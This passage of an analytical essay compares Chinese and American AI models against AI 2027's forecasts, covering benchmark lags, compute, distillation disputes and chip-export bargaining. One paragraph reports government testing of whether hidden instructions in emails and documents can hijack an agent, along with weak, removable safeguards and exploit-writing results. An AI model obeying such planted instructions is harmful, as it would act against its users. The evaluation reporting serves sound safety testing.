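| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | OpenAI GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Z.ai GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | OpenAI GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.0 months |
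| Moonshot Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Google Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |

R1's one-month lag was exceptional, and the figure depends on the index used. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, which corresponds to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released early versions of o1. On Epoch AI's scale, R1 was clearly better than o1-mini, one of those early versions, and only the full o1 surpassed it. Kokotajlo and colleagues suspected that R1's true lag was longer than the month between the launches of the full o1 and R1. The Progress Index supports their suspicion using only public models.

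The gap widened in the second half of 2025. The best American score rose by more than six points, while the best Chinese score rose by less than one, even though Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all released new flagship models. In November, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

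Chinese progress picked up in 2026. The top Chinese score on Epoch AI's index rose by 3.4 points between late January and late April, about as fast as the American frontier usually moves. GLM-5.2 followed in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the American frontier at release.

K3.1 Pro came closer still. It has the same base as K3 but much more training by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error on tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At launch it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it a score of 55, the fourth highest of 215 models, but EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi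 K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models in early December.

In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said could rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba kept the weights private, so outside testers can't run the model on their own machines, as they can with Moonshot's. If other Chinese companies do the same, comparisons between open and closed models will become a less accurate measure of the gap between the two countries.

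The lag at release, measured on the Progress Index, fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Other measurements don't show a steady decline. Epoch AI put open-weight models three months behind on average in October 2025, and four months behind by May 2026. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* found that the lag was shrinking on one headline index but had stayed at around five months on average across 18 benchmarks. The post's title extends the shrinking trend to full parity on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found Moonshot 93 days behind.

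On balance, the gap widened after R1, narrowed in 2026 and has no clear trend over the two years. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This is consistent with the shorter lags in the table if Epoch AI measured the time from each American score until a Chinese model matched it, as its minimum of four months suggests.

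DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai each held the Chinese record on Epoch AI's index at some point between January 2025 and April 2026. AI 2027 uses DeepCent to stand for several companies. This works well for measuring the lag but hides the competition among them.

### Why a company's own tests show a smaller gap

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro, released in April 2026, level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

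CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))*

CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260:

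*10^((1,260 − 800) / 400) ≈ 14*

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's differ mostly because they come from different tests. V4 Pro did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on well-known public benchmarks, but much worse on two tests whose questions are not public, which developers can't easily prepare for. V4 Pro scored 46% on a set of visual puzzles, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a test CAISI wrote that asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

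*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post comparing results on 17 benchmarks, finds the same pattern. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Public questions can end up in training data, and companies can tune their models to the benchmarks customers look at. American companies do this too, so the larger gap on private tests shows only that Chinese companies gain more from it.

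Other Chinese companies also published flattering comparisons. In Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI might favour American models, since it is part of the US Commerce Department and the White House has told it to study Chinese ones. But it chose its benchmarks before it had the results, and it has also reported smaller gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025. That is a lag of 6.1 months in mid-2026, almost exactly what AI 2027 predicted.

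Comparisons of scores suggest that there is hardly any gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives the difference as 2.7%. Converting such a percentage to months requires knowing how fast the scores rise. On Epoch AI's index, K2.6 was 5% behind GPT-5.5 Pro, the best American model of April 2026, but that 5% equaled more than half a year of progress at the usual rate.

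Old benchmarks also make the leading models look closer in ability than they are, because every good model eventually gets nearly full marks. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* therefore uses a different set of benchmarks for each period and scales the scores so that the period's best is 100. On this scale, DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

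### Mathematics, coding, hacking and robustness

GLM-5.2's results vary widely by subject. The table compares them with the best American score in CAISI's assessment. Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic did not release to the general public.

| Subject | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 99% | 100% (GPT-5.5) |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 91% | 96% (GPT-5.5) |
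| Science | FrontierScience | 75% | 83% (Mythos Preview) |
| Coding | SWE-Bench Verified | 75% | 90% (Mythos Preview) |
| Coding | PortBench | 42% | 80% (Mythos Preview) |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive | 39% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| Hacking | ExploitBench | 21% | 57% (Mythos Preview) |

The mathematics scores are nearly equal because the problems come from school and student competitions, and all leading models can now solve them. These scores don't show whether Chinese models are also close on research mathematics. GLM-5.2 got its score with a special prompt from Z.ai and scored 5% to 10% lower without it.

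Coding agents have to plan, use tools and correct their own mistakes over a long task, and here the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. GLM-5.2 did no better on PortBench than DeepSeek V4 Pro had two months before. But Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found a smaller gap using data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can finish. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best closed models have a horizon 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and that the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months:

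*5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months*

Mozilla also finds that the open models' horizon doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, but these are fitted trends and the next American release could easily change them.

The gap in hacking narrowed in early 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute ran 70 tests of specific skills and found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. Import AI (2026), which quotes the results, adds that the lag is somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack over many steps.

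UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models managed six and seven. A separate test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never ran its own code on the target, but the best American models did so for about half of the flaws.

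In mid-October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in hacking. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week later but deliberately reduced its ability to write exploits before publishing the weights, as Maier describes. The published model's hacking scores therefore don't show how strong a hacking model Moonshot could build. Even a model six months behind can do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

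According to the same page, open-weight models are about seven months behind at following the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, a test of visual and spatial reasoning.

The lag in robustness is harder to express in months. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. This was an improvement on the autumn of 2025, when CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in both security and performance. GLM-5.2's safeguards remained weak. It never refused to help in ten exploit-writing tasks, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove its safeguards.

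### Did an open-weight model match Agent-0?

Agent-0 is fictional, so checking the claim requires a real model in its place. AI 2027 calls it OpenBrain's "latest public model" in the chapter on late 2025, after describing the agents of mid-2025. The best candidates are OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, xAI's Grok 4 from July and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August.

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), above o3 (147.3) and Grok 4 (147.4). It was 1.8 points below GPT-5, well within the margin of error, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April. AI 2027's claim therefore held if Agent-0 corresponds to the best models of mid-2025, and came true a little late if Agent-0 corresponds to GPT-5. A stricter comparison would be Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which K2.6 had not matched.

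AI 2027 was right about how quickly open-weight models would follow the leaders but too optimistic about how quickly the leaders would improve. It predicted that agents in mid-2025 would solve 85% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A year later, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so the claim about open-weight models fails if they had to match the abilities AI 2027 predicted. American models were late as well, since CAISI measured only 81% for GPT-5.5, although its scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

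AI 2027 assumed that Agent-0 would take 10²⁷ operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴, less than a hundredth as many.

### The models that labs keep to themselves

AI 2027 compares DeepCent with OpenBrain's best models, whether or not the public can use them. In the scenario OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 and releases it in early 2026, after several competitors have caught up with Agent-0. A test of released models misses any such delay:

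*lag between best models = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay*

Here the delay is the time from finishing a model to releasing it. Labs rarely disclose this, but OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. The first Chinese model in Epoch AI's table to reach o3's score was Kimi K2.5. It came 9.4 months after o3's release but 13 months after the announcement. (The version OpenAI announced may have been weaker than the one it released, which would make the longer figure too high.)

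If American labs held their models back for four months before release in mid-2026 and Chinese labs for one, GLM-5.2's six-month lag would become nine months. If American labs waited only two months, it would be seven. These delays are guesses, but the true lag was probably longer than six months, because American labs have the larger lead to protect and Chinese labs gain customers and attention by releasing models quickly.

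On PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified, the restricted model Mythos Preview was only two or three points ahead of the best American model on general sale. On ExploitBench it scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5. Judging by this one model, restricted models in mid-2026 added much more to the American lead in writing exploits than in ordinary programming.

The gap may have grown since. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Both companies have commercial reasons to let people think they have better unreleased models, but these concerns came from employees and could hurt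 sales.

If American labs hold back their best models, Chinese labs will seem to catch up even if they don't. Suppose American labs released nothing for three months but kept improving their internal models. A Chinese lab that also made three months of progress would look three months closer on every public index, though the real gap would be unchanged. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, so the drop from 130 days to 64 is weak evidence that Moonshot has got closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI can build.

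Chinese labs have unreleased models too. Moonshot had a version of K3.1 Pro with stronger hacking skills than the one it published, and outsiders know very little about what DeepSeek or Alibaba use internally. A large secret advance in China seems unlikely because the companies are short of chips and publish their models quickly.

AI 2027's prediction of a six-month lag has therefore held for released models. But the scenario compares the best models on each side, including unreleased ones, and that comparison can't be tested with public evidence. If the prediction is wrong for those models, the scenario probably makes DeepCent too strong.

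## Why Chinese models stayed close with less compute

AI 2027 was about right on how far Chinese models would trail, but it expected China to stay that close by merging its labs, and China did not merge them. The AI Futures Project explained its reasoning in "Why America Wins", which compared the two countries' chips, energy and researchers and concluded that "it all comes down to compute". If so, separate Chinese labs with small stocks of chips should have been much more than six months behind.

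### The argument in "Why America Wins"

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. No single company uses a whole country's chips, so a five-to-one national advantage may be compatible with a lag of only three to six months. Google had about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%.

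The AI Futures Project expected China to put 10 of its 15 percentage points of the world's compute into one project. If it did, the leading American company, with 15% to 20% of the world's total, would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as that project.

The AI Futures Project also considered whether Chinese talent could make up for fewer chips. It supposed that China might eventually have two to four times as much talent as America. In its model of automated research, having a thousand times as many top researchers makes progress only 25 times faster, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. It concluded that China's advantage "barely even registers" on this scale.

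That last step is doubtful. If speed rises as a constant power of the number of researchers, the model's figures give an exponent of about 0.47:

*1,000^0.47 ≈ 25*

*4^0.47 ≈ 1.9*

Four times the talent would then almost double the speed of research, which is about as large as the compute advantage the AI Futures Project expected the American leader to have. The project's stronger arguments are that America also recruits worldwide and that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

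### One lab's compute against OpenAI's

DeepSeek's R1 was already hard to explain by compute in January 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation. About 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s, which leaves some 30,000 of the much weaker H20s. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021:

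*10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 + 10,000 × 0.32 ≈ 28,000 H100e*

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024. That is 14 times as much, yet R1 was only one to four months behind, depending on the index.

For 2026 the comparison is rougher, because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American labs so far. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Anthropic had about 1.19M H100e at the end of that year. If the two Chinese companies got as much compute per dollar, they had at most 119,000 H100e between them. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had about 16M H100e installed and running at the time:

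*MiniMax and Zhipu: 119,000 ÷ 16M ≈ 0.7%*

*OpenAI: 1.74M ÷ 16M ≈ 11%*

OpenAI therefore had about 15 times as much compute as both companies together. Six months later Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which the US government's testers placed about six months behind OpenAI.

A compute ratio can be converted to time. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so:

*lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(4)*

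For the ratios of 1.5 to 2 in "Why America Wins", this gives a lag of 3.5 to 6 months, almost exactly the lag forecast there. For a ratio of 15, it gives 23 months. Zhipu had no more compute than OpenAI had in early 2024, but it matched a model that OpenAI released in December 2025. "Why America Wins" correctly forecast the lag but not its cause.

The ratio overstates the difference in research compute. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to serve around a billion users. A startup with far fewer users can use a larger share of its compute for research. If MiniMax and Zhipu had used all of their compute for research and training, OpenAI's advantage would have been about seven to one, which still corresponds to 17 months.

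### Published methods and staff movement

"Why America Wins" also attributes small gaps to leaks of algorithmic secrets. Researchers can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it and reading papers about it, and companies hire each other's staff. The AI Futures Project thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

Labs that know an approach works can imitate it without spending resources on ideas that don't, and some have done so very quickly. Before DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team built a similar system in about seven months. The team's system scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half as much compute to train. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, several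 other labs built their own reasoning models within months.

Access to current methods shortens the expected lag. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a quarter each year. On those estimates, the leader's chips and methods together improve about 16-fold a year. A lab with a fifteenth of the leader's compute but equally good methods would be 12 months behind instead of 23, and one with a seventh of the leader's research compute would be about 9 months behind.

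Epoch AI doubts that copying alone can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they cannot simply be copying known methods.

Staff movement seems less important than publication. DeepSeek hires only in China, according to Patel and colleagues, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, though DeepSeek has reportedly offered promising candidates over $1.3 million. But The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an 89% drop in the migration of AI talent to the United States.

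### Efficient designs and the $6 million model

DeepSeek's best-known savings are in memory. A model stores data about each token it has read or written in the KV cache, which can fill a chip's memory in long conversations. Patel and colleagues credit DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced in May 2024, with shrinking this cache by about 93%.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two further methods, which the model uses in different layers. In one, the model compresses each group of tokens into a single entry and then uses only the most relevant entries. In the other, it compresses the text much more heavily but uses every entry. For a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. A chip limited by memory can therefore serve ten times as many very long conversations, a large benefit in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

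These designs let China do more with its chips, but give it little lasting advantage because DeepSeek publishes them. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy any published improvement almost immediately. Epoch AI adds that a lab short of compute has more reason to risk an unusual design. It also notes that the largest advances, such as modern language models and reasoning, came from Google and OpenAI.

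The dispute over DeepSeek's efficiency began with V3, the base model for R1. Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025) gives DeepSeek's own figures of 2.78 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. That is about 57 days and costs $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Meta used 39.3 million chip-hours for its Llama 3.1 models, 14 times as many.

The AI Futures Project's "Why America Wins" answers that the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion. But that figure is Patel and colleagues' estimate of the cost of all DeepSeek's servers, which also ran experiments, the company's chatbot and High-Flyer's trading, and could later train other models. The $6 million covers only the computing for V3's pre-training, not staff, data, earlier experiments or the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek has not published the cost of developing V3, which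 must fall between the two figures.

A fairer comparison is with the cost of training one American model. Patel and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, in the tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3 cost a fifth as much, and six months of ordinary algorithmic progress would have halved the cost anyway. DeepSeek was therefore ahead of the trend, but not by enough to make up for a fourteenfold difference in compute. A month before R1, Google had also released a cheaper reasoning model that beat R1 on the few benchmarks that Google reported.

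### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese labs distilling American models against the owners' terms of service.

In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defenses (Taipei Times, 2026). The memo referred to accounts linked to DeepSeek employees, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

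Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic says it identified the companies through network addresses, account data and, in DeepSeek's case, traces that led to specific researchers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would make good training data for a reasoning model. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Lawfare describes a later allegation that operators affiliated with Alibaba conducted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026.

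To judge whether these quantities matter, Epoch AI guesses that an exchange averages 10,000 tokens. It also notes that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to teach smaller models to reason. The table applies both figures to Anthropic's allegations.

| Accused lab | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000 each | Compared with 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 times |
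| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 9 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 33 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 72 times |

The amounts of data Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba collected would be enough to improve a model noticeably. DeepSeek's would not, unless the data was unusually good or DeepSeek also collected a lot from OpenAI, which has published no comparable figures.

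Epoch AI estimates, from what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation can let a lab match the results of several times as much compute. It thinks this narrows a tenfold compute gap but doesn't close it. Small models can learn only part of what a large one can do. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a science test, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 33.8%. Learning to reason also takes large-scale trial and error, which a model trained by distillation still has to do for itself.

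ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is among the Chinese companies with the most chips, yet DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai set the Chinese records on Epoch AI's capabilities index. This fits the idea that distillation helped them, but it is weak evidence because ByteDance is only one company and concentrates on consumer apps.

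None of the three labs accused in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the allegation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

Both governments joined the dispute in September. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use.

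That is a fair description of the technique, but it does not address the claims about fake accounts. The accusers' case is also incomplete. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Counting the exchanges a lab collected does not show how much worse its model would have been without them.

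### Rented chips and flattering benchmarks

Rented chips explain more about the largest Chinese companies than about the startups. MiniMax and Zhipu rent most of their computing, so the spending comparison should already include it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis has estimated that ByteDance's largest cluster there could reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, or about 625,000 H100s. That would be over a third of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, and would make it much easier to explain how ByteDance stayed close than how Zhipu did.

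Public benchmarks make trailing labs look closer to the leaders than they are, as the tests on private questions show, and distillation can add to the effect. A lab that collects a rival's answers on common types of problem will improve most on those. The White House similarly warned in a memo, reported by ASIS International, that distilled models can seem comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. Patel and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead.

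The table combines the explanations, using the earlier formula and assuming that distillation makes compute go three times further.

| What the Chinese lab has | Compute ratio | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 15 | 23 months |
| Current methods | 15 | 12 months |
| Current methods, and all its compute free for research | 7 | 9 months |
| The same, plus distillation | 2.4 | 4 months |

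Measured lags mostly fall between the last two rows, at about six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The formula is crude and assumes that a lab's whole stock of chips determines how good its next model will be. But it suggests that a lab with less than 1% of the world's compute can stay within a year of the leader without any single surprising advantage. Several factors are large enough to explain the gap, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

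### Who benefits from the compute argument

The companies that allege distillation also compete with the labs they accuse. In its May 2026 essay on 2028, Anthropic argued for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI. It believes these policies could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. They would also help its business, since cheap Chinese models compete with Claude and Chinese companies rent chips in a market where prices had risen about 30% that year.

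Anthropic calls the existing controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and distillation. This account is hard to refute, because a wide gap would show that the controls work and a narrow one that they need strengthening. Anthropic also argues that distillation itself requires advanced chips, so that controls limit it. This is weak for simple training on a rival's answers. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so for a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time, as R1 does, MiniMax's 130 billion tokens would take:

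*6 × 37 billion × 130 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10²² operations*

That is under 1% of the compute Epoch AI estimates for R1. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where a lab might use Claude to write tasks or grade answers but still has to train its own model on the tasks.

Nvidia and the Chinese government have interests on the other side, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Beijing wants its companies free from US restrictions. Statements from Chinese AI companies are therefore useful evidence for the importance of compute. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, said the gap between the two countries may be widening, which is awkward for someone in his position to admit. Other Chinese executives say the chip shortage is a main constraint, though perhaps partly to persuade Beijing to allow more imports.

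### If AI does the research

The best defense of the AI Futures Project's argument is that copying a leader takes much less compute than leading. Compute could then determine who leads, while leaks and distillation determine how far behind the others are. This fits the record, since Chinese labs stayed close without taking the overall lead. But it weakens the scenario's case for centralization. If Zhipu could stay six months behind with less than 1% of the world's compute, China did not need to merge its labs to stay close, though it might have needed to in order to take the lead. The formula above puts a merged project with 10% of the world's compute and current methods only two or three months behind.

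Compute may also become more decisive. Once AI systems do most AI research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, which compounds its advantage. Anthropic and Epoch AI both make this argument, though Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the effect was not yet game-changing. A leading company could also keep its best research model private, so that rivals could not distill it by training on its outputs.

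If this is right, the lag should grow as American labs automate more of their research, even if the ratio of compute stays the same. Public models do not show this yet. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release than R1 had been, even though OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026 and China's total compute grew by about a quarter in the first half of the year. The effect might appear first in internal models, so better evidence would be a lab's own records of how much its research speeds up when its AI researchers get more chips.

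So far, some companies with plenty of compute have failed to pull away from those without it. Meta's AI lab had about 1M H100e at the end of 2025, but K3.1 Pro overtook its Muse Wonder model in October 2026. SpaceXAI had 615,000 H100e and then agreed to rent a data center with about half that much to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. The price is good evidence that compute is valuable to a lab that already has a leading model, but SpaceXAI's decision to rent out the data center suggests that chips alone do not produce such a model.

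## Bargaining between Washington and Beijing, and Taiwan

AI 2027 treats American chip controls purely as a security policy. The White House tightens them as AI improves, and China has nothing to bargain with. The scenario says that by August 2027 China's "only advantage is centralization".

On 4 April 2025, the day after AI 2027 came out, China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals that American industry gets mainly from Chinese refineries. Over the next year and a half, the two governments negotiated over metals, tariffs, soybeans and chip technology together. The United States loosened or tightened its chip controls partly because of these negotiations, which have no counterpart in the scenario.

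### What China could withhold

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The seven metals in the April rule include dysprosium and terbium. Manufacturers add small amounts of these to magnets so that the magnets stay strong at high temperatures, for example in electric car motors and missiles. The rule quickly caused shortages, and Ford stopped work at its Chicago factory for a week in May 2025 because it ran out of magnets.

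The machines that make AI chips depend on rare earths, though the chips themselves contain hardly any. Lithography machines use strong rare-earth magnets to position wafers, and toolmakers line etching chambers with yttrium compounds that withstand plasma. China also dominates the supply of gallium, used in radar and power chips, and germanium, used in optical fiber and infrared sights. It generally banned exports of both to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington put high-bandwidth memory under export controls.

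On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader rules. They added five rare earths to those already controlled and, for the first time, covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover chips made in Taiwan. Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports used to make logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, a category that includes every leading AI chip. TSMC's suppliers could therefore have needed Beijing's permission to keep its factories running.

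### The truce of autumn 2025

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025, three weeks after the announcement, and agreed to a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side promised. China would suspend the October rules, license exports of rare earths, gallium and germanium to American users, end its investigations of American chip companies, and buy soybeans. The United States would cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspend several measures for a year from 10 November.

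One of the suspended measures was the affiliates rule, which BIS had issued on 29 September 2025, ten days before China's announcement. It extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. Without the rule, a listed company can buy through a subsidiary until BIS finds and lists that subsidiary too. The suspension therefore made it easier to smuggle chips, although it didn't change which chips China could legally buy.

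The White House exaggerated China's concessions when it described the new licences as the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. Global Rift reports that exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the seven metals in December 2026. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) still listed shortages of yttrium and scandium, two of the seven, among the American concerns that China had promised to address. The truce also helped carmakers more than missile makers, because China kept its ban on sales of dual-use goods to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

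### Which chip decisions were part of the bargain

The evidence that Washington traded chip policy for metals varies from one decision to the next.

| American decision | Chinese step at about the same time | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Allows sales of chip-design software again, July 2025 | Speeds up rare-earth licences | China's Commerce Ministry announced the two together |
| Promises H20 licences, July 2025 | Speeds up rare-earth licences | American officials said so publicly |
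| Suspends the affiliates rule, November 2025 | Suspends the October rules | Both are in the same agreement |
| Allows H200 sales, December 2025 | Keeps to the truce | Timing only |

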